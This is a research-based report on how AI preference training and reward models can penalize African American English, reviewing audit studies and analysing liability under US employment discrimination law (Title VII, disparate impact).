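# Legal exposure when AI alignment training penalizes the language varieties of protected groups

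## How preference training can penalize a dialect, and the law it may breach

Developers train large language models in stages. A model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, and later stages make it usable as an assistant. In one of these, preference tuning, which accounts for much of what the industry calls alignment, developers adjust the model toward the answers that people, or models used in their place, rate more highly. This passes on the raters' preferences, which can include a preference for one variety of English over another. Audits have found that the scoring models used in this training can rate the same content differently when the wording changes from Standard American English to African American English.

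Employers, schools and public agencies use AI systems to screen applications, grade writing and answer questions, so a system that favors some varieties of English over others can keep someone from getting a job or lower their grade. American employment law forbids discrimination by race and national origin, and restricts rules that look neutral but exclude one group more than another. Whether this law covers a penalty on dialect depends on how the penalty affects a person and what that person can prove.

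### African American English as a language variety

A language variety, or dialect, is a particular community's form of a language, with its own regular grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation. Standard American English (SAE) is the variety American schools teach and readers expect in formal writing. African American English (AAE), also called AAVE, AAL or Ebonics, is the variety many Black Americans speak. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), an audit of six language models, puts the number of AAE speakers at over 30 million.

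Linguists regard AAE as a variety with its own rules, not as SAE with mistakes. In December 1996, the school board of Oakland, California, recognized AAE as the language of many of its pupils, and the press ridiculed the board for it. The Linguistic Society of America replied in its *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997) that AAE is "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties."

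AAE uses the verb to distinguish what someone is doing now from what they usually do, where SAE needs an adverb. In *Suite for Ebony and Phonics*, Rickford gives the examples "He runnin," which means that he is running now, and "He be runnin," which means that he usually is. Leaving out "is" also follows rules. Pullum (1997) explains in *Attacks On Ebonics Overlook The Facts Of Language* that a speaker may drop the verb only in the present tense, and only when it is unstressed, not negated and not marking a habit. So "he good" is grammatical AAE, but the verb has to stay in "what color he is" because it is stressed at the end of a phrase. Russian and Hungarian have much the same rule.

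### From annotators' choices to a tuned model

The classic method of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers begin with a model that can already follow instructions and have it write two answers to the same prompt. An annotator picks the better one. The developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single score. Then they have the original model write new answers, score each with the reward model, and change the original model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

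One formula connects the annotators' choices to the scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Answer A has a 50% chance of being preferred if the scores are equal, and a 73% chance if it scores one point higher than B. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

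Suppose annotators compare pairs of answers with the same content, one in SAE and one in AAE, and pick the SAE version 60% of the time. The scores that best fit those choices are higher for SAE by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. A mild preference across the group is enough to produce this gap, even if no annotator thinks AAE is wrong.

The tuning step can then magnify this preference. Developers usually penalize the model for drifting from its starting point, and a number, β, sets the strength of the penalty. In the standard setup, training that reaches its optimum multiplies the starting odds of one answer over another by e^(gap/β). With a gap of 0.41 and a β of 0.1, the multiplier is about 58, so a model that began by writing the two versions equally often would end up writing the SAE version about 98 times in 100. Real training stops short of the optimum and β varies between projects,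 but a 60–40 preference among annotators can still lead the model to write the SAE version almost every time.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, so it does not remove the pairs' bias against a dialect. In DPO, an answer's score is the ratio of its probability under the tuned model to its probability under the starting model. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire et al., 2025) compared these ratios to audit DPO models alongside ordinary reward models.

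The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing. If a reward model subtracted a point from every answer to an AAE prompt, the tuned model would be unchanged, because both answers share the prompt and the deduction cancels. A dialect penalty affects tuning only if it lowers one answer's score more than the other's.

### Where a dialect penalty can enter

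*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes the OpenAI researchers who built InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences, as saying "we are aligning to our preferences." They wrote the labeling instructions, and they counted it against candidate annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. This screening favors people who already judge text as the researchers do. Annotators who do not speak AAE may also misread it. Rickford asked 25 white and 25 African American listeners whether "She bin married," with the stress on "bin," meant that the woman was still married. It does, and 23 of the African American listeners got it right, compared with only 8 of the white listeners. Mire and colleagues add that people who do not speak AAE often hear it as obscene or offensive, which matters when annotators are asked to pick the more harmless answer.

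Outsiders can rarely check who the annotators were. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), citing a survey of developers in Chalkidis's *Decoding Alignment* (2025), reports that after 2022 the makers of major models virtually stopped disclosing annotators' backgrounds or training. The make-up of the annotator group can change how the resulting model behaves, as it did in work by Ali and colleagues cited in *Hidden Consensus* (2026).

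The preference pairs can also introduce a bias against AAE. Mire and colleagues ran a dialect classifier over preference datasets and found little AAE. A reward model that has seen few AAE examples must rely on what its base model learned from general text, or on superficial patterns. Lambert lists several such patterns that preference data is known to teach, including a preference for long answers and undue weight on an answer's opening words. An answer is also labeled "chosen" only because it was preferred to the alternative shown with it. If the few AAE passages in a dataset appear mostly in rejected answers for some other reason, such as a weaker model having written them, the reward model could learn to treat the dialect itself as the fault.

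Developers also give annotators long written instructions, and most readers will take a request for "professional" or "well-written" text to mean SAE unless the instructions rule that out. Pooling the annotators' votes adds to the effect. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that the method assumes combining the votes of annotators who disagree recovers the true signal. That assumption is doubtful for dialect. If AAE speakers are a small part of the workforce and find an answer natural but the other annotators find it rude, a single pooled score will mostly reflect the others' view. Developers also replace some human choices with those of a language model, which has its own dialect biases, and Lambert notes that nobody outside the laboratories knows the mix of human and model choices used for the latest models.

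None of this guarantees a consistent penalty against AAE. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) found that the direction of the score gap depended on the type of task.

### Three routes to a person

Preference training can penalize a dialect most directly when a company uses a model to score people's writing. A reward model takes in text and returns a number, and the text can be a job applicant's written answer or a student's essay as easily as a chatbot's reply. A company can also use a general language model as the grader, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge. In either case, any dialect gap in the scoring directly affects the person's result. Pairwise training determines only the difference between a reward model's scores for answers to the same prompt, so a firm that compares the scores of applicants who answered different questions is relying on differences that training did not determine.

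A tuned model can also make or advise on a decision about someone when nobody has asked it to grade their English. For example, a recruiter might paste in a cover letter and ask whether to interview the writer. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that models rate the character traits of people who write in AAE less favorably, and it lists hiring and education among the areas where this could cause harm. It is harder to say how much of this bias comes from preference tuning, since a model may learn the association during pretraining and tuning may merely fail to remove it.

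The last route is poorer service or unwanted rewriting. In one test by Mire and colleagues, a reward model scored a refusal higher when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" When the prompt was the AAE version, "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it scored an answer that gave out a number higher. A model tuned on such scores would learn to be less careful with AAE speakers. Yang found that models also reason somewhat less accurately on problems written in AAE. On rewriting, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports that five of six models chose "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room" to follow the line "But I ain't doing no dishes."

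Rewriting text in SAE is not always harmful. Someone drafting a job application may want it, and Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that wrote in AAE as less trustworthy than one that wrote in SAE. The complaint is that the model rewrites text in SAE when the user has not asked for it.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on job discrimination, supports two kinds of claim. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, such as race, and it requires intent. The plaintiff need only show that the trait was a motivating factor, even if there were other reasons. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification, regardless of intent.

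The second claim looks more promising for dialect penalties. Bains (2026), a civil rights lawyer writing for the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, notes that few AI systems are designed to discriminate, and that trade secrecy and complexity hide how they work. A developer who never considered AAE had no discriminatory intent for a plaintiff to prove, whereas an employer's instruction to a model to mark down applicants who "sound Black" would be evidence of intent.

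Disparate impact goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Until 1965, the company's power station at Draper, North Carolina, employed Black workers only in its Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. On July 2, 1965, the day Title VII took effect, the company began requiring new employees to pass two aptitude tests to work outside the Labor Department, in addition to having the high school diploma it already required. In North Carolina, 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In a separate case, 58% of whites and 6% of Blacks had passed a set of tests that included the same two. The company had never seriously studied whether diplomas or test scores predicted good work, and white employees hired before the diploma rule were doing satisfactory work without one.

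The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, and the Supreme Court left that finding in place but still ruled against the company. Chief Justice Burger wrote that Title VII also forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation," unless the employer can show business necessity, meaning that the practice relates to job performance. In a remark that bears closely on dialect, he wrote that "basic intelligence must have the means of articulation" if a test is to measure it fairly, and noted that the Black workers had gone to inferior segregated schools.

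Later cases, beginning with *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* in 1975, divided the argument into three steps. *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* lightened the employer's burden of proof in 1989, and Congress responded in 1991 by writing the burdens into the statute.

1. The plaintiff must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. According to Bains, this usually takes a statistically significant gap, measured among people who were qualified and available for the job. If the plaintiff can show that the parts of a decision process cannot be pulled apart, the court may treat the whole process as one practice, which could help where a model's score disappears into a recruiter's overall judgment.
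2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity." A preference for SAE might pass for a copy editor and fail for a warehouse worker. A vendor's reputation will not do the work: the guidelines that the Court endorsed in *Griggs* said that a professional's having prepared a test does not justify its use.
3. The plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. For a dialect penalty this might be a different model, or a retrained one, that picks good workers equally well with a smaller gap.

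Business necessity is not a defense to intentional discrimination. An employer also may not close a scoring gap by adding points for Black applicants, because the statute forbids adjusting test scores by race. Retraining a model to score both dialects alike is probably safer, because it changes the test for everyone. The three steps remain law, but an April 2025 executive order told federal agencies to abandon disparate impact as far as they can, which leaves enforcement largely to states and private plaintiffs.

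Title VII lists race, color, religion, sex and national origin, but not language or dialect. A plaintiff who lost a job because she speaks AAE therefore has to tie the penalty to race or national origin, and courts have often resisted treating the way people speak as either. Similarly, a gap in scores between two dialects does not by itself show a gap between two races. Rickford and Pullum both note that not all African Americans speak AAE, and Rickford adds that Southern white dialects share some of its features.

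## Audits of reward models and preference updates for dialect bias

A gap between dialects can stand in for a gap between races only if the dialect gap exists. Researchers test for one by rewriting a text in another variety without changing its content, running both versions through a model and comparing the numbers. Mire and colleagues did this in 2025 with 17 reward models, and Yang did it in August 2026 with ten newer ones. *Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, October 2026) applied the method to the changes that each stage of training makes to a model. The results do not all agree, and anyone who wants to use them in court needs to know why.

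### An earlier warning from global Englishes

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared models before and after alignment, using transcripts of a guessing game played by Americans, Indians and Nigerians. In the game, one player gives hints and the other has to name a secret word. The models received each transcript up to the correct guess and had to supply the word.

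Before alignment, the models got about 5% to 8% of the words right, with a gap of roughly one point between the groups. Alignment raised accuracy for every group but most for American speakers, and the gap grew to as much as 17.1 points. Most of that growth came before preference tuning, during supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers. In one Mistral model, that stage added 29.3 points for American speakers, 20.3 for Nigerian and 15.2 for Indian. Preference tuning changed much less.

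Ryan and colleagues also examined a reward model called Starling, which on average rated 99.4% of other countries below the United States. The language model that its developers tuned with those scores did not seem to pick up the bias. Evidence of bias in a reward model is therefore a reason to test the tuned model but cannot replace that test.

### Seventeen reward models and two kinds of text

Mire and colleagues used RewardBench, a public test set in which each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. They removed the programming items because translating the keywords in a program breaks it. Software then translated the rest into AAE, using ten grammar rules and ten rules that respell words to reflect pronunciation. AAE speakers had vetted both sets of rules in earlier work. They judged that the respellings kept the meaning but were only moderately natural. For example, one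 translated reply offers to look at blood test results if the user will "uploat" them. The reward models tested were open and had at most 20 billion parameters.

All 17 reward models picked the better answer less often in African American English (AAE) than in Standard American English (SAE). The average drop was 4 points and the largest was 7, and 12 of the drops were statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. Both answers in each pair were in AAE, so a flat deduction for dialect would have canceled out. The drop therefore means that the models were worse at telling a good answer from a bad one in AAE. This interpretation assumes that people who preferred an answer in SAE would still prefer it in AAE, which the researchers checked only on a limited sample.

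The next test compared scores for the SAE and AAE versions of the same text. *Rejected Dialects* reports the gap as Cohen's d, the average difference divided by the spread of the scores, so that models with different scales can be compared. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A positive value means that the SAE version scored higher. On the machine-translated pairs, all 17 models had positive values, from 0.44 to 1.03.

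The researchers then repeated the test on human-written pairs, mostly social media posts in AAE with SAE versions by human translators. Six models scored SAE higher, nine scored AAE higher, and two showed no significant difference. SOLAR-10.7B went from 0.47 in favor of SAE on the translated pairs to 0.65 in favor of AAE on the human-written ones.

The paper also correlates each text's reward with a classifier's estimate of how AAE-like the text is. A negative correlation means a bias against AAE. (One sentence in the paper says the reverse, but the table's caption and the surrounding argument make the intended meaning clear.) On the human-written texts, nine of the 17 correlations were negative, which suggests more bias against AAE than the paired test did. The two measures gave significant results in opposite directions for three models. The paired test is the better evidence because it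 holds the content fixed, whereas a correlation across many texts also reflects differences in topic.

The last test bears most directly on preference tuning. The reward models were given a prompt in AAE with the same reply in either AAE or SAE. All 17 scored the SAE reply higher, by 0.34 to 0.85. When the prompt was in SAE, the gaps were 0.39 to 0.96, so writing the prompt in AAE hardly reduces the preference for an SAE reply. Since both replies answer the same prompt, tuning would act on this difference. However, the result rests entirely on the machine-translated text.

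### Ten newer models and a fixed answer

Yang tested reward models from three developers, ranging from 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each of the 1,200 reasoning problems had an SAE and an AAE version, both paired with the same correct answer. If a model responded only to content, it should have given both versions the same score.

Eight of the ten models scored the same problem differently depending on its dialect, with five giving higher scores when it was in SAE and three when it was in AAE. The direction also varied by kind of problem, and all ten models favored SAE on some kinds and AAE on others. Averaged over the models, SAE scored 0.43 points higher on algorithm problems, while AAE scored 0.08 higher on logic and 0.14 higher on planning. Math problems showed no clear gap. None of these effects was larger than a Cohen's d of 0.25, and the point averages give more weight to models that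 use a wider scale.

Closely related models also gave opposite results. The research institute Ai2 built one reward model on the base version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and another on the version trained to follow instructions. The first scored SAE problems 0.41 points higher than AAE problems, while the second scored AAE problems 0.19 points higher, so an audit of one would have misled a buyer of the other.

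Yang also scored single words and word fragments to test whether the models penalize dialect vocabulary wherever it appears. The prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, in one word or subword. Items found only in the AAE texts, such as "lil," scored higher on average than items found only in the SAE texts, such as "Calculate." Yang concludes that any penalty depends on context rather than on the words themselves. This seems right, but the evidence is limited because the two lists do not match in meaning, and "Calculate" may be a bad answer to the prompt for reasons unrelated to dialect.

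A deduction tied to the prompt cancels out, so the gaps Yang reports do not show that tuning would push a model toward SAE. They would matter if a company compared raw scores across users, for example to decide which customers its chatbot had served well.

### What a training update rewards

Reward models are only one step in building an assistant. Kou and colleagues tested the assistants themselves, using ten open "lineages," models whose developers published a version after each stage of training. They wrote 287 requests and put each into SAE, AAE, British English, Australian English, Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore) and other varieties. They measured how far the replies moved toward the user's variety and expressed this as a ratio. For AAE, a ratio of 1 means the replies to the AAE and SAE versions of a request differ in dialect as much as the requests do, and 0 means the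 replies do not differ in dialect. They excluded words the model copied from the request.

Training moved replies toward standard English for everyone. OLMo-2-7B matched British spelling at a ratio of 0.171 before alignment and 0.058 after direct preference optimization. Its ratio for African American English (AAE) grammar was already 0.022 or less before alignment and ended near zero. Five commercial chatbots, including GPT-5.3-chat and Claude Sonnet 4.6, matched AAE at 0.009 at most, compared with 0.089 to 0.207 for British spelling and 0.116 to 0.502 for Nigerian Pidgin. The models can still write AAE when instructed to. With such instructions, OLMo-2-7B used AAE features at 57% of the rate in real AAE text, compared with about 1% by default.

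Two models that both answer everyone in SAE may still have learned different things, so Kou and colleagues also examined the update, meaning the change that one stage of training makes to a model's probabilities. They call their measure the matching bonus. For AAE it is

bonus = [u(AAE request, AAE reply) − u(AAE request, SAE reply)] − [u(SAE request, AAE reply) − u(SAE request, SAE reply)]

where u is the amount by which the stage raised the log-probability of a reply to a request, per token (a token is a word or part of a word).

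Suppose a user writes about "my sister, who keep dragging me to the movies," and the model can reply with either "who keep dragging you" or "who keeps dragging you." The first bracket measures how far training pushed the model toward "keep" for this user. The second measures the same push for a user who wrote "keeps." If the bonus is positive, training favored the AAE reply more for the user who wrote in AAE than for the user who wrote "keeps."

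After DPO, the bonus for AAE was negative in nine of the ten lineages. In OLMo-2-7B it was −0.018 per token, which adds up to −1.8 over a 100-token reply. Since e^(−1.8) is about 0.17, the update multiplied the odds of the AAE reply over the SAE one by a factor about one-sixth as large for the AAE user as for the SAE user.

After an adjustment for length and for how likely each reply already was, the bonus for matching British and Australian spelling exceeded the bonus for AAE and Singlish in all ten lineages, by an average of 0.020 per token. Without the adjustment, the bonus for AAE and Singlish was larger in one lineage, OLMo-2-32B, because its update favored unlikely replies of every kind much more strongly than the other lineages' updates did.

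This result is weaker than ten out of ten suggests. The researchers registered their predictions and analyses before the main runs and added this comparison later. The registered statistical model gave a positive effect in nine lineages, but the effect was clear in only two. Its pooled estimate was 0.006, with a confidence interval from −0.030 to 0.041, which includes zero. The comparison also sets British spelling against AAE grammar, and changing "color" to "colour" is a smaller departure from SAE than dropping a verb ending, so it cannot separate the effect of a variety's prestige from the effect of the kind of feature.

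Several registered predictions failed outright:

- The researchers expected the gap between matching prestigious and stigmatized varieties to grow mainly at the preference stage. In the replies it shrank at both stages, from 0.230 before alignment to 0.141 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.087 after DPO in OLMo-2-7B.
- They expected models to match informal SAE more than AAE. After DPO the models matched neither.
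- They expected more formal replies to users of stigmatized varieties than to users of equally informal SAE. After DPO, 19 of 24 comparisons showed slightly less formal replies, and none showed more formal ones.
- They expected that adding training pairs in which the AAE or Singlish reply wins would raise matching step by step. It did nothing at 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 pairs, and worked only at 60,000, an amount they added to the plan afterward.

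The preference data for OLMo-2-7B contained little dialect. The researchers' detectors for AAE or Singlish flagged only 0.81% of the prompts, and the true share is probably lower. When a panel checked 13 messages from real chatbot users that the AAE detector had flagged, it found genuine AAE in three. The chosen and rejected replies to the few AAE prompts in the preference data contained about the same amount of AAE, so the data doesn't support the idea that AAE was concentrated in the rejected replies. It seems more likely that general training toward polished SAE answers carried over to users whom the data barely included. A developer could produce that pattern without making any decision about AAE.

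### Calibrated accommodation pairs

Kou and colleagues also tried to change the pattern. Simply rewarding dialect replies goes wrong because the model starts using dialect with people who never used it themselves. With the most added data, replies to SAE users gained about 0.56 dialect features per 100 words.

Their remedy, calibrated accommodation pairs, uses preference data to set limits on the amount of dialect in replies. In half of the added pairs, the preferred reply has about as much dialect as the user's message, and the rejected reply is in plain SAE. In a quarter, the preferred reply again matches the user's level of dialect, but the rejected one is exaggerated, with dialect features in every sentence. In the remaining quarter, the user writes in SAE, and an SAE reply is preferred over the exaggerated one. Together these pairs made up a third of the DPO data.

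In OLMo-2-1B, a small model, this raised the matching ratio by 0.173 over a control, measured on dialect features absent from the added pairs. Replies to SAE users gained almost no dialect, and the model followed instructions as well as before. Matching barely rose when the researchers left out the pairs for SAE users. Without the pairs against exaggeration, it jumped to 0.583, and dialect also appeared in replies where the user had explicitly asked for standard English.

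Even the full method met only two of the five preset criteria. Dialect features were only 17% as dense in replies to AAE users as in the users' own writing. The model still put some dialect into its replies when asked for standard English. In a larger model, Qwen3-8B, matching rose by 0.017, short of the preset minimum of 0.02.

This would give some help to a plaintiff looking for a less discriminatory alternative, because it shows that developers can change how a model treats dialect by changing its preference data. But the preference pairs change the English a model writes, and nobody has tested whether they also change the score it gives to an applicant's essay. It is also unclear how many AAE speakers would want the change. Kou and colleagues cite research in which Black American participants preferred mainstream English from a model in formal settings and were more open to AAE in informal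 ones.

### Why the results differ

The reward-model results look contradictory mainly because the tests varied different things.

| Test | What changed dialect | Models scoring SAE higher | Models scoring AAE higher | No clear gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rejected Dialects*, machine-translated pairs | The reply | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| *Rejected Dialects*, AAE prompt | The reply | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| *Rejected Dialects*, human-written pairs | A text with no prompt | 6 | 9 | 2 |
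| Yang, reasoning problems | The prompt | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Some of Yang's other measurements suggest that the split within Mire and colleagues' results isn't just a matter of the models marking down odd text produced by the translation software. AAE text from a similar rule-based tool was about 3.1 times as surprising to language models, per token, as the matching SAE, and human-written AAE tweets were about 2.9 times as surprising. If surprise alone drove the scores, the two kinds of text should have had similar results. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a study of language models that judge answers in different languages, likewise found that surprise accounts for only part of their preference for English.

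The lack of prompts may matter more. The human-written texts had none, so Mire and colleagues gave the reward models an empty prompt. Reward models learn to rank answers to a question, so their scores for tweets that answer no question are hard to interpret. Mire and colleagues recommend having AAE speakers write prompts and replies in both varieties, which would be the obvious way to settle this. No such test seems to have appeared by late 2026, nor any repeat of their design on newer reward models. Kou and colleagues planned to include released reward models but did not run them.

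Whether the dialect is in the prompt or the reply probably explains much of the difference between Mire and colleagues' large gaps and Yang's small ones. *Fairness or Fluency?* similarly found that the language of the answer influenced the judges more than the language of the question did. The matching bonus measures something else. If an update made AAE replies less likely by the same amount for every user, the two brackets would cancel and the bonus would be zero, even though the update had disfavored AAE. A model could therefore pass Kou and colleagues' test but fail Mire and colleagues'.

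The remaining differences between tasks and models are harder to explain away. Yang kept the design constant, yet the sign of the effect still changed between algorithm and planning problems, and between two closely related Llama-based reward models.

### From an audit to a claim

None of these audits followed a decision about a real person in a deployed system. The researchers scored benchmark answers, tweets and reasoning problems, and counted dialect features in chatbot replies. A hiring tool adds its own instructions, and perhaps a scoring guide, a cutoff and a recruiter who may overrule the result. Any of these can enlarge a small gap between dialects or make it irrelevant. An applicant's writing may also contain far fewer AAE features than the test texts did, since people who speak AAE at home often write job applications in something close to SAE.

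A plaintiff bringing a disparate-impact claim must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The audits' results vary too much across models and tasks to support an inference that an employer's tool very likely penalized AAE. A defendant could answer Mire and colleagues' 17 out of 17 by citing the nine models that scored human-written AAE higher and Yang's results on logic problems. General findings like these can justify an investigation and help show that a developer had reason to check for bias, but they cannot establish how a particular product affected a particular group of applicants.

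A claimant therefore needs a test of the tool that made the decision. It should use the same version of the model, because two reward models from one developer can lean in opposite directions. It should also use the same instructions, the same task and the kind of writing that applicants submit. AAE speakers could write matched versions of actual answers, which would avoid inventions like "uploat." The test also needs enough different texts, because running the same essay through a tool a thousand times reveals very little about how the tool would treat another essay. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), which tested models as annotators, collected 144,402 responses from 19 models in its dialect experiment, but its main statistical test rightly counted only the 15 or 20 pairs of texts behind them.

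Such a test could show that the tool responds to dialect, but the claimant would still have to show that Black applicants passed the screen less often, which takes data on selection rates. Outsiders can rarely get either kind of evidence on their own, because the vendor controls the model and the employer has the applications.

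## Experiments in which language models judge dialect speakers

Reward-model audits measure how a model scores a text. Other experiments test whether dialect affects how a model judges the person who wrote the text, which matters when a model helps an employer choose between applicants. Most of these experiments find prejudice against dialect speakers. Experiments that change only an applicant's name often find a small preference for Black applicants, and the same model can show both biases.

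### The matched-guise method

Sociolinguists use the matched-guise technique to study attitudes to speech. Listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects and rate the speakers on traits such as intelligence. In the strictest version, one person makes both recordings so that only the variety changes. American listeners who hear AAE identify the speaker as Black more often than chance, and they apply racial stereotypes to the speaker even when they haven't been told the speaker's race.

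Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the technique to language models. They placed a text in a prompt such as "a person who says [text] tends to be" and recorded the probability that the model gave to words like "intelligent" or "lazy" as the continuation. One AAE text begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream," and its SAE counterpart begins "I am so happy." The prompt never mentions race. For n pairs of texts, the association between a word x and AAE is

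score(x) = (1/n) Σ log [P(x | AAE text) / P(x | SAE text)]

A score of zero means dialect makes no difference on average, and a positive score means the word is more likely after AAE. If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 2% after the AAE text and 1% after the SAE text, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69.

The researchers used 2,019 AAE tweets with SAE translations. They also ran the test on 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect, which mixes the effect of dialect with that of topic. This second test is less rigorous but more realistic, since the posts processed by a tool that screens applicants' social media would differ in both. The two sets of tweets gave broadly similar results, and the main figures combine them. A lawyer who wants to show the effect of dialect alone would therefore need the separate results for the paired tweets.

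### Stereotypes, jobs and verdicts

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They took their adjectives from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies begun in 1933 in which Americans picked words from a list to describe ethnic groups. The five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated most strongly with AAE included "ignorant," "lazy" and "stupid." These three words were also among the five that people chose most often for African Americans in 1933 and 1951. When the prompts named African Americans, the models' associations were much more positive. The researchers call the prejudice triggered by dialect "covert" and that triggered by naming the group "overt."

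In the employment test, the models matched occupations to the writers of the texts. They associated AAE least with jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist, and most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard. Jobs more strongly associated with AAE tended to have lower prestige, though the strength of association accounted for only about 19% of the variation in prestige. The pattern was weaker in GPT-3.5, which linked AAE mainly with music and entertainment.

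The models then judged imaginary trials in which the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. They convicted 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in AAE and 62.1% when it was in SAE. In a second test, the defendant had committed first-degree murder, and the models had to choose between a sentence of life in prison and one of death. They chose death for 27.7% of the AAE tweets and 22.8% of the SAE tweets. The rates themselves mean little because a real court would not decide a case on a tweet alone, but the gap between dialects is evidence that dialect alone can change a decision.

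Hofmann and colleagues also ran the test on Appalachian English and on text with errors added, and concluded that a general bias against dialects or errors could not explain the stereotypes. This matters because the link to race would be harder to argue if a model marked down any writing that departs from SAE. They also found that each of eight AAE features triggered stereotypes by itself and that texts with more of these features triggered stronger ones. An applicant who drops a single verb in a cover letter would therefore probably face a smaller effect than the tweets produced.

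### What human feedback changed

To test how preference tuning affects this prejudice, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI trained with human feedback. They rated the models' top adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The rating for overt stereotypes about African Americans rose from 0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. The rating for covert stereotypes about AAE speakers rose only from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that was not statistically significant.

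According to the paper's abstract, preference training widens the gap between overt and covert stereotypes, but the gap widened only because the overt stereotypes improved. The comparison also uses one pair of models, which differ in more than their use of human feedback. It is good evidence that dialect prejudice can persist after this training, but weaker evidence of what the training changed.

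Hofmann and colleagues suggest that this happens because people recognize overt racism and train models to avoid it, while the common preference datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat AAE and SAE speakers alike. A developer who checks for racism by asking a model about African Americans would see an improvement and could wrongly conclude that the problem was gone. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in AAE text written by models, which contained stereotypes about African Americans but had a more positive tone than AAE written by people.

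### Ratings in isolation and side by side

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets to test three newer models: Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model. Each model rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as politeness, articulation and laziness. Each tweet appeared either alone or next to its counterpart in the other dialect.

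When shown one tweet at a time, all three models tended to rate the SAE versions higher on good traits and lower on bad ones. Cohen's d was between 0.59 and 0.69 for articulation and below 0.2 for determination. These values are not comparable with those for reward models, because here d is the mean difference divided by the spread of the differences within pairs. Showing the two versions together widened most of the gaps, by an average of 52% in DeepSeek-V3.

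The paired test may exaggerate how much dialect would count in an ordinary comparison, because the two answers have identical content and differ only in dialect. Employers often want candidates ranked, which may make the test seem closer to real hiring, but two applicants never submit the same answer in two dialects. The widening was also inconsistent in other Llama models that the researchers tried. Ties and the order of the candidates can also affect comparisons. In a preregistered study cited in *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring models in India, they mattered about as much as the demographic traits under test.

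Telling the models which tweet was in AAE widened the gaps further for DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT-4 model in the paired test. This result is compatible with Hofmann and colleagues' finding that overt prejudice is milder, although the researchers present it as contrary. Hofmann and colleagues named a racial group, while this experiment named a dialect. A developer can train a model to speak well of African Americans without changing its associations with AAE.

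The researchers also tried counterfactual fairness finetuning, which trained Llama-3.1-8B to give the AAE version of a tweet the same score it had given the SAE version. When tweets were rated alone, this shrank the average gap on about half of the traits. The paper is inconsistent about which traits improved, listing intelligence as improved in its introduction but as worsened in its results section. When tweets were rated side by side, the gap shrank on four traits and grew on eight. Instructing the models to be fair helped in a majority of cases, but the effect varied from run to run. A plaintiff could not yet present either method as a proven alternative that an employer should have adopted.

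### Silent correction and activation steering

Dialect can also change how a model labels a message, even when the model isn't asked to judge the writer. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested six open models on labeling tweets as positive, negative or neutral. Software translated each AAE tweet into SAE and back, and the main comparison kept only natural-sounding examples whose label was unchanged after translation back into AAE. Even so, the SAE version received a different label from the AAE original in 13% of cases for Gemma 3 and 48% for Llama-3.1-70B. A company that ran this kind of analysis on interview answers could record the same answer as positive or negative depending on the applicant's dialect.

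The researchers also gave the models the first half of a tweet in AAE and compared an AAE ending with an SAE one. All six models assigned a higher probability to the SAE ending. When asked to choose between the endings, the models differed more. Phi-4 chose SAE 60% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 was close to even, and Gemma 3 chose AAE 63% of the time. But Gemma 3 chose AAE only 43% of the time on the separate tweets used to test the researchers' remedy. A different sample of tweets seems unlikely to account for a 20-point drop, so Gemma 3's apparent preference for AAE is doubtful.

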